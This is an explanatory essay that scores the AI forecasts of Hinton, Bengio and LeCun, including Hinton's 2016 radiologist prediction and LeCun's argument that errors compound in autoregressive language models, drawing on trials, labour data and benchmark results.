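# AI forecasts by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and how they turned out

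## The three forecasters and how a forecast can be scored

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. A deep learning system is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. It learns through a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, Bengio works at the Université de Montréal and LeCun at New York University. All three have made public predictions about AI's future. The most famous is Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists. LeCun has long argued that the technology behind chatbots cannot lead to human-level intelligence. Since 2022, Hinton and Bengio have come to expect human-level intelligence much sooner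 than they did before.

### The CIFAR programme

The three worked together through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Hinton joined in 1987 as a fellow of its first programme. Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that neural networks met widespread scepticism at the time and funding repeatedly dried up. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to launch a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its aims were to work out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years, and LeCun was an early member.

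CIFAR later renamed the programme Learning in Machines & Brains, and Bengio and LeCun became its co-directors, according to Brain Canada's *Learning in Machines and Brains*. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page now lists Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind as co-directors, with Hinton as a distinguished fellow, Bengio as chair of the advisory committee and LeCun as an advisor. CIFAR last renewed the programme in 2025.

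### Why people listen, and how far they should

For most of that history, the three worked on methods that most of their field doubted. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recalled in "Deep learning", a review article in the journal Nature, that mainstream vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the type of neural network LeCun had worked on for years. Vision researchers quickly adopted these networks after 2012, when a deep convolutional network almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods on about a million images in 1,000 classes. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the three the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel prize of computing. According to Silicon Republic's *'Nobel prize of computing' reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution*, the association placed them among a small group who stayed committed to neural networks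 when many of their peers doubted the method could work. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The three saw something important decades before most of their colleagues did, and it would be silly to ignore them. But they bet on a direction without giving a date. In 1992 Hinton wrote in Scientific American that "sooner or later" research on neural networks would converge on the learning methods that evolution had found. Many new applications would then become feasible, and a lot of data about the brain would suddenly make sense. The applications came, but in 2014 Hinton still thought science was probably a long way from understanding how the brain learns.

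When Hinton did give dates, they were bad ones. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, where he took his doctorate, he remembers shouting matches with a supervisor who thought neural networks were nonsense. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI, the rival approach built on hand-written rules of logic, if he couldn't make his networks work in six months. Each time, he ended up needing another six. He jokes that it was lucky he didn't tell the supervisor it would take 50 years. Hinton was eventually right that neural networks would work, but he would have scored badly on timing because he kept missing his six-month deadlines.

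Labour markets are further still from what the three know best. How many people an occupation employs depends on pay, on licensing and liability rules, and on how much more of a service customers buy once it gets cheaper. People learn little about these from designing neural networks. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because many researchers hold an unpopular view for thirty years and prize committees choose from those who turned out to be right. Being right about one question, even a very important one, is therefore weaker evidence of general foresight than it looks.

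### Some terms

Most of the later forecasts concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents. LLMs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explains that the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures a lot of information about the word. Vectors can be more or less alike, whereas bare symbols can only be the same or different.

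LLMs are usually autoregressive: they produce one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens already written. In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole text is a product,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The formula matters because one of LeCun's arguments against LLMs starts from that chain of multiplications.

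Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of human-level AI vary enough to shift a forecast by years, so each forecast has to appear with the forecaster's own definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people on nearly all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive.

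### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires the forecaster's exact words and the date he said them. Retellings tend to be bolder than the original, and leaving out a "perhaps" can make a tentative guess look like a blunder. The wording and the date together determine when the forecast falls due. "Within five years", said in November 2014, falls due in November 2019. "Over the next few years" gives no exact date, so the scorer has to choose a number of years and state it. Five seems fair.

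A forecast can also be unclear about what the forecaster expected to happen. "AI will take over subtitling" could mean that software can write good subtitles, that broadcasters use the software, or that subtitlers lose their jobs. The last may come years after the first, or never. Capability, use and effect therefore each need a separate mark: right, wrong, late (it happened, but after the due date) or not yet due. The record should also include what the forecaster said afterwards, because admitting and explaining a miss is different from moving the date without saying so.

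An undated forecast can turn out right but never wrong, because the predicted event could still happen later. At most, it can get credit for predicting the right direction.

Some remarks aren't forecasts, even if they name a year. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) showed a slide asking whether computers would be as intelligent as humans by 2045. He guessed that computers fell short of the brain's power by a factor of about a million. Closing that gap would take roughly twenty doublings, or 30 years at one doubling every 18 months (a common version of Moore's Law, the long-run growth in chip power). The same slide warned that computing power wasn't the only thing that mattered and that Moore's Law might not last that long. The arithmetic therefore couldn't answer the question, and LeCun didn't predict human-level AI by 2045.

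### Hinton's YouTube remark, 2014

In November 2014 Hinton answered readers' questions on Reddit, and KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) reproduced the highlights. Hinton thought that understanding videos and text would be the most exciting area of the next five years, and he would "be disappointed" if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened".

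The due date is November 2019. "Disappointed" is weak wording and gives no probability, so calling this a forecast is a little unfair to Hinton. His claim was only about capability, not about who would use such a system or what would follow.

Whether the forecast came true then depends on what counts as a "story". If one sentence is enough, it had come true before Hinton made it. In 2013, *YouTube2Text*, by Guadarrama, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, had already presented a system that described a short clip in a brief sentence with the actor, the action and its object. Hinton presumably meant more than that, though even single sentences were difficult at the time. According to *Translating Videos to Natural Language* (2014), which came out a month after his remark, most existing methods worked only in toy domains with a small vocabulary. The more natural reading of "story" is several connected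 events, told in order, that a person would accept as an account of the video.

On that reading the remark missed its date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a regular contest in video analysis, and *TRECVID 2019* (Awad, Butt and colleagues, 2020) describes the round held in the year the forecast was due. Ten teams entered the video description task, which used 2,054 clips of about six or ten seconds each. The people who wrote the reference answers covered who, what, where and when in a single sentence, and on average rated the clips as easy to describe. The organisers had removed videos with several unrelated segments because even humans struggle to describe them. A contest only shows what researchers thought worth testing, and somebody may have had a better system. But researchers who could already narrate whole YouTube videos would be unlikely to compete at describing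 such short clips.

*Visual Storytelling via Predicting Anchor Word Embeddings in the Stories* (2020), from two months after the due date, tested systems that write stories for sequences of photographs rather than video. The systems beat a human writer on every automatic measure, each of which compares a story with reference stories. But when 150 crowd workers compared stories for 150 photo sequences, they much preferred the human ones. Someone who relied on the automatic scores would have concluded that the systems were better storytellers than people.

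This had changed by May 2024. *Synchronized Video Storytelling* (2024) tested two general-purpose OpenAI models together, with GPT-4V describing each scene of a video and GPT-4 turning the descriptions into a story. Thirteen advertisers rated a sample of 30 stories for relevance, attractiveness and coherence. The pair did far better than the older GPT-3.5, which repeated itself and sometimes described the picture instead of telling a story. A purpose-built model did better still on coherence and attractiveness. These ratings fit Hinton's words imperfectly, because advertisers want a sales pitch more than a faithful account. By November 2026, *Clips2Story* (2026), a system that turns clips into a narrated storyline, was evaluated partly on whether its narration was well organised and made people curious about what happens next.

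The mark is "late", by less than five years. Hinton doesn't seem to have returned to the remark. The nearest thing to a follow-up is the trio's Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, in which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) called a related but different task, representing the plausible continuations of a video, "essentially an unsolved problem". Hinton has become modest about forecasting in general. In *Predicting the future is like looking into fog*, an excerpt from an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he says that you can see clearly for one or two years and have no idea beyond that. Most of the five years in his own remark fell outside that range.

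### The Nature review, 2015

The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues ends with a short section on the future of deep learning. The section contains at least five forecasts, though few people remember it for them.

| What they expected in May 2015 | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised learning becomes "far more important in the longer term" | None | Right on direction |
| Deep learning makes a large impact on language understanding "over the next few years" | 2020, reading "few" as five | Right |
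| Recurrent networks, which read text one element at a time, understand it much better once they learn to attend selectively to parts of it | None | Right, but the field then moved on from recurrent networks |
| Much of the progress in vision comes from convolutional and recurrent networks that learn by trial and error where to look | None | Open, though the field mostly went another way |
| Major progress comes from combining learned representations with complex reasoning | None ("ultimately") | Right on direction |

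The first row contains the most impressive forecast. Unsupervised learning means learning from data that no human has labelled. It was out of fashion in 2015, and the trio acknowledged in their review that the successes of supervised learning, which needs labels, had overshadowed it. They expected it to make a comeback because people and animals learn mostly by watching the world, without being told the name of every object.

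Unsupervised learning did make a comeback, by a slightly different route. In their 2021 lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described language systems that train by predicting missing words in unlabelled text, a form of unsupervised learning that researchers call self-supervised. These systems use the transformer, a design that stacks layers of attention. The three researchers wrote that transformers had "revolutionized" language processing and that industry used them routinely, so the language forecast was right about use as well as capability. They were judging their own forecast, but hardly anyone would dispute their judgment. They had not predicted in the review that text would come first. Learning from video, which is much closer to the animal learning that inspired the forecast, was still unsolved in 2021.

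These forecasts were also easier than they look, because the three were predicting the success of research that they and their students were doing at the time. They had inside knowledge of the work and could help make the forecasts come true, an advantage nobody has when predicting what hospitals will do.

### Misses that people remember and hits that they forget

Journalists still quote the radiology remark ten years on, but almost nobody quotes the forecast about unsupervised learning. LeCun also made a successful forecast that is now mostly forgotten. In May 2014, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he recommended several promising areas to newcomers, including unsupervised learning by "prediction-based methods for temporal/sequential signals". That is a decent description of how an LLM learns, although LeCun later became the best-known critic of LLMs. But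 it was one item in a long list, and a longer list is more likely to include something that turns out to be right.

Hinton's answers in a single Reddit session show the same unevenness. Besides the YouTube remark, KDnuggets reports him saying that he believed for the first time that deep learning would do real reasoning "in the not too distant future". That forecast has come true. He also thought the long-term future of machine learning would quite likely be something that most researchers then regarded as utterly ridiculous, which is impossible to score. These are only the answers that an editor found interesting in December 2014.

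A fair hit rate would need a complete list of each man's predictions, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Nobody kept such a list. Instead, other people have gone through decades of talks, interviews and posts and picked out the lines that later looked foolish or prophetic. Without a total, three misses could be out of ten forecasts or three hundred, which would be very different records.

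## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who specialise in medical imaging, such as X-rays and MRI. In October 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Quartz (2023) also quotes the hedge that followed: "It might be 10 years, but we got plenty of radiologists already." Hinton's reason, as transcribed by the trade site DOTmed, was that deep learning would "get a lot more experience", presumably because software can learn from far more scans than a doctor sees in a career. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

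The forecast's deadline was therefore October 2021, or October 2026 at the latest. Retellings often leave out the second date. *Premature Autopsy*, from The Pennsylvania Gazette, quotes the forecast with an ellipsis in place of the mention of ten years.

In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview with Big Technology, Hinton says he didn't think of the remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". His memory seems to be wrong. Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held the conference on 27 October 2016 at the Rotman School of Management, the University of Toronto's business school. The economist Joshua Gans was there, and recalls Hinton speaking with "extraordinary confidence" on stage beside Bengio and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Neither of them challenged him, though when the moderator later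 asked another speaker for a timeline, Bengio joked that serious scientists don't give one. The moderator doesn't seem to have found Hinton's remark important, since his summary of Hinton's contribution that day, in *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning* (Jurvetson, 2016), doesn't mention radiologists. Hinton may well have said the same thing in a hospital too, since Zhang (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference*, called it a joke that he "frequently made".

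People have also disagreed about what Hinton was predicting. In the recording, he says that AI will read scans better than radiologists. Zhang understood him to mean that radiologists' jobs would be gone in five years. In 2026, Hinton summarized his prediction as saying that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". The remark needs to be split into four claims, which are that AI would read scans better than radiologists, that AI would take over the reading, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and that radiologist training should stop.

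### Does AI read scans better?

Hinton knew most about the claim that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, and it has held up best. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that as early as 2017, a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But good test results have misled people in this field before. Early computer aids for mammography did well in trials, and by 2010 American clinicians were using them on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics, those that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

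Randomised trials in real screening programmes are therefore much more informative than benchmarks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI highlighting suspicious areas.

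Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, without more false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The AI group had 12% fewer (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the 18% upper limit was just within that margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstated the result by presenting the 12% reduction as established. The evidence was stronger for a 44% cut in radiologists' screen-reading workload, reported in the trial's interim results.

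These results are good news about AI, but they don't test Hinton's claim, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing staff. The timing also counts against Hinton, because this was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening and it had been running for only six months when his five years ended.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, from March 2026, tested Google's system reading alone on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. Both figures are low compared with the Swedish ones, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers that surfaced long after the scan. The system correctly cleared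 94.3% of women without cancer, and the radiologist 95.2%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan.

The newest test, of a model called DAMO RADAR, is much broader and covers 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. The Chinese company Alibaba and its hospital partners published the model in the journal Science on 18 September 2026, less than six weeks before the outer limit of Hinton's forecast. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model and 26 radiologists read scans from the same 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists and slightly worse than the other three, who were senior. Fifteen of the 26 were junior, and in practice radiologists would also use a patient's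 history and laboratory results.

Hinton's forecast that AI would outperform radiologists can fairly be called right for some scans, though for anything as broad as an abdominal CT, AI took closer to ten years than five. Nobody has shown that AI outperforms radiologists in radiology as a whole.

### Has AI taken over the reading?

The second claim is marked "wrong" at both dates. Hinton thinks the change is happening slowly, and in June 2026 he cited "of the order of a hundred" federally approved AI systems for interpreting scans. That figure is probably far too low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such products and publishes a list of them. An analysis that AuntMinnie covered in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counted 1,094 radiology devices up to December 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) adds another 135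 from the first half of 2026.

Not all of these interpret scans. In *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, Carey found that image-processing software was the most common type in the July 2025 update, accounting for 58 of 211 new devices. Removing a similar share from the whole list would still leave many hundreds of devices.

But a long list of products is weak evidence that AI is taking over radiologists' work. Mousa explains that most of the products look for a single finding in one type of image, and that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of American scans. About half of US radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists described using AI to decide which scans to read first, improve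 image quality and help summarise reports.

Payment, regulatory and liability rules also keep a doctor in charge. Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The FDA sets a much higher bar for software that works without a physician than for software that assists one. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has signed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

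People disagree about how much of the delay comes from the rules and how much from the technology. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". If Katz is right, the rules are now the main obstacle. But regulators have reasons for caution. According to Mousa, a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than humans on average will make some mistakes they wouldn't.

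Developers used to need fresh FDA approval whenever they retrained a model. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance. About a tenth of the devices cleared in 2025 came with such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Do hospitals need fewer radiologists?

Hospitals need more radiologists. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Radiology Business reported in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Mayo clearly isn't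 typical, since its staff grew several times faster than the national workforce, but the national figures also count against Hinton's forecast.

The shortage continued after the forecast's outer limit had passed. In November 2026, Jones wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand. Hospitals were also struggling to find technologists, the staff who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area had about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Jones has an interest in the subject, as someone who runs workforce programmes for a large hospital employer there. But the job postings also indicate a shortage, so the third claim is wrong.

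The fourth is advice rather than a forecast, and Gans thinks it took Hinton outside his expertise. The advice was bad for anyone who took it. Radiology residency, the specialist training that follows medical school, often lasts five or six years in the United States. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022, around the end of Hinton's five years, and entered a very good job market.

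Hinton's forecast may have put some medical students off radiology. US medical graduates filled only 41% of American radiology residency places in 2020, which The Pennsylvania Gazette attributes to a fear that the career was too risky. Other applicants may have filled the remaining places, however, and Hinton wasn't the only person making such predictions. By 2025 American programmes were offering a record 1,208 places. Still, the radiologist Tonie Reincke worries that talk of replacement discourages students and worsens the shortage, in which case the forecast helped to make itself wrong.

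### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has admitted the mistake twice. In the second and better account, in May 2025, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to work together, with AI making them "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", as The Decoder quoted him in *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. His explanation that he meant only image analysis fits what he said about deep learning doing better than radiologists, but not his advice to stop training them, which only makes sense as a claim about jobs.

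In June 2026 Hinton called the forecast a "bad prediction" and said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree and a physics PhD who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job just interpreting scans.

Such jobs do exist. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded a radiology AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. But Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Reading scans is only one of the many tasks in a radiologist's job. Gans and his co-authors had made much the same point in their book *Prediction Machines*, after looking into what radiologists do. They listed several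 roles that would stay with humans for a while, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

The distinction explains why the profession survived, but not why it grew. If AI took over the 36% and nothing else changed, hospitals would need roughly a third fewer radiologists. Demand for their work must have increased.

Hinton's answer is that health care is "elastic": when AI makes reading cheaper, doctors order more scans. Price elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price, and is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Some assumed numbers show how strong the response would have to be. Suppose reading makes up 30% of a scan's price and AI saves 20% of the reading time. If the whole saving reaches the buyer, the price falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Each scan now takes 0.8 times as long to read, so the number of scans must rise by a factor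 of 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 25%, just to keep radiologists' reading hours level. The elasticity this requires is

ln(1.25) / ln(1/0.94) ≈ 0.223 / 0.062 ≈ 3.6.

(The logarithms assume that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. Dividing 25 by 6 gives 4.2.) An elasticity that high would mean demand responds very strongly to price, especially when insurers pay much of the bill. A larger time saving wouldn't lower the required elasticity, which is about 3.8 for a 30% saving. If reading made up half the price, an elasticity of about 2.1 would be enough for the original 20% saving. But that would only keep hours level, and the number of radiologists went up.

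US radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites from the Journal of the American College of Radiology. Cheaper reading is unlikely to explain all of this growth. Over the past decade Americans have got older and more of them have gained health insurance, so demand would have grown even without AI.

Radiologists' other work also limits how much time faster reading saves. Suppose reading takes 36% of a radiologist's time, as in the 2012 study, and the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Saving 20% of reading time then saves only about 7% of total time per scan, and 8% more scans would keep radiologists as busy as before. An ageing population could create that extra demand without any fall in price.

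Hinton's explanation looks more plausible if shorter waits, like lower prices, increase demand for scans. Mousa reports that when American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images don't explain the whole increase. But doctors seem to order more scans when results come back sooner, and AI could have the same effect even if prices don't change.

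In a June 2026 interview, Hinton said he didn't know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists in future. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists helping on a few tricky ones. He was much surer about call centres, where he thinks demand is less elastic and AI will replace all the workers. He didn't give a date for either forecast.

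## LeCun's claims about the limits of language models

Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would change radiology. LeCun's best-known forecasts are about what LLMs can't do, so if they are wrong, they underestimate LLMs. He has argued that long LLM answers almost surely go wrong, that a model trained on text will never learn some simple physical facts, and that LLMs will be largely obsolete by about 2030.

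### Error compounding

LeCun made the first argument in slides and posts in 2023, under the slogan that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed". He repeated it at New York University in September 2025, in a talk that the marketing trade site PPC Land covered. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent of each other. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

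P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With one error per thousand tokens (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time and an answer of 10,000 tokens 0.005% of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage at the same accuracy. To get 90% of its 10,000-token answers right, a model could make only about one error per 95,000 tokens. In his slides, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

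The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged in March 2024 that independence is "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

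The share of answers without errors depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model still gets one token in a thousand wrong on average, but its errors come in runs of 20, perhaps because it misread the question. A 1,000-token answer then contains 0.05 runs on average, and about 95% of such answers have no errors, compared with 37% if errors are independent.

Critics also point out that many different wordings can be right. This objection is weaker because LeCun's set of correct answers can include all of them. It works better against another version of the argument, which a commenter posted under the online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. The commenter argued that if a model's word choices differ at all from people's, its texts become exponentially less likely to be something a person would write as they get longer. In this argument, their probability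 relative to typical human text shrinks like exp(−nτ), where τ measures the mismatch per token. The essay's author replied that users want text that makes sense, not text that a particular person might have written. The commenter also assumed that τ is always positive, but a model that always picks the most likely word can produce text that is more probable than what people usually write.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave Meta's Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model sometimes continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. At other times it went on as if Zuckerberg ran another company, but even occasional recovery changes the calculation of how errors accumulate.

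Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose an answer slips off track with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.05. In the long run slips and recoveries must balance, so the probability p of being on track satisfies

0.001 × p = 0.05 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.05 / 0.051 ≈ 98%.

The probability then settles at about 98% within roughly the first hundred tokens and stays there, whether the answer runs to 10,000 tokens or a million. These numbers are only an illustration, and Miranda leaves open whether real systems fit this model better than LeCun's.

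Ending on track is also a lower standard than never making a mistake. A 10,000-token text would still contain about ten slips, each lasting 20 tokens on average. Such slips are acceptable in rough working that leads to a correct final answer, but not in a contract in which every clause counts.

LeCun's argument still holds for actions that nobody can undo. An AI agent that wires money to the wrong account can't reverse the transfer by correcting itself in later text. If one error in a hundred is irreversible, the original formula applies again, with e at about 0.00001. The agent then has a 90% chance of avoiding an irreversible error over 10,000 tokens, but only a 37% chance over 100,000.

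### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with skilled people, mostly on software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes. The task length at which the best models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

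Some of the same data also supports LeCun. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that the results fitted fairly well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less. Errors did seem to compound over a task, but the failure rate was falling too quickly for LeCun's word "doomed" to be accurate.

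The errors weren't independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models carry out long series of simple steps. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

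The most striking counterexample to LeCun's formula is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, so on LeCun's assumptions the agents should have had almost no chance of completing a long one.

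The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute matters for judging how original the AI was, but not much here, because the proof had to be free of errors whoever thought of the method.

### Do reasoning models refute LeCun?

LeCun's defenders can reply that the systems of 2026 do much more than imitate text. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. The models write out long workings before they answer, so they can drop a bad idea along the way. Developers can also run many attempts and keep the best (a form of search), or have a proof checker reject faulty steps so that the model tries again. Miranda thinks the useful comparison may therefore be between autoregressive models with and without a checker, rather than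 between autoregressive models and other systems.

The forum user Razied, an early defender of LeCun whom *Contra LeCun* quotes at length, agreed with him that LLMs would drift into nonsense but had a better diagnosis. Razied blamed training by pure imitation rather than the autoregressive method, because a model that has seen only human writing has rarely seen the kind of mistakes it makes itself, let alone how to correct them. Razied thought the cure would be a vast collection of model mistakes with their corrections, and that it was "unlikely to ever exist" because it would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Training by trial and error removes the need for such a collection, since the model makes its own mistakes and learns from the attempts that recover.

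LeCun predicted part of this. He complained to Fridman in March 2024 that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. He expected many systems "over the next few years" to plan their answers before giving them, which reasoning models now do. But he also expected their design to be "extremely different from" that of autoregressive LLMs. The new systems would improve an abstract representation of the answer step by step, and only then turn it into words. He dismissed the alternative of generating many candidate answers and picking the best as "incredibly wasteful", which it may well be, but it worked.

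LeCun was right that plain next-token prediction wasn't enough, but wrong that the problem was "not fixable". His exception for "a major redesign" doesn't really cover reasoning models, which still write one token after another. Developers have mainly changed how they train and use the models, and if that counts as a major redesign, almost any improvement would.

### The object on the table

LeCun made the second claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that "there's no text in the world" that explains this. He said a machine trained on text was "never going to learn about this", however powerful it became, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is".

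A forecast that something will never happen can be proven wrong at any time but never confirmed. LeCun's claim soon turned out wrong. GPT-4 could answer the question in 2023, and today's chatbots answer it easily.

Two facts limit what this result shows. First, LeCun's example became well known, so the internet now contains plenty of text explaining what happens to the object. Changing the object or the furniture is a fairer test, though current models handle that too. Second, many recent models have learned from images as well as text, so their answers don't strictly test what a machine can learn from text alone.

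LeCun doesn't seem to have withdrawn the example. When he returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024, Fridman suggested a model could work out gravity from the millions of jokes people make about dropped cups. LeCun still thought most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text". But he allowed that an LLM could probably learn from reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. His doubts were now about more complicated situations that a model "may never have encountered", a much more cautious claim than his earlier "never".

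He supported it with a calculation. An LLM of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much as the LLM.

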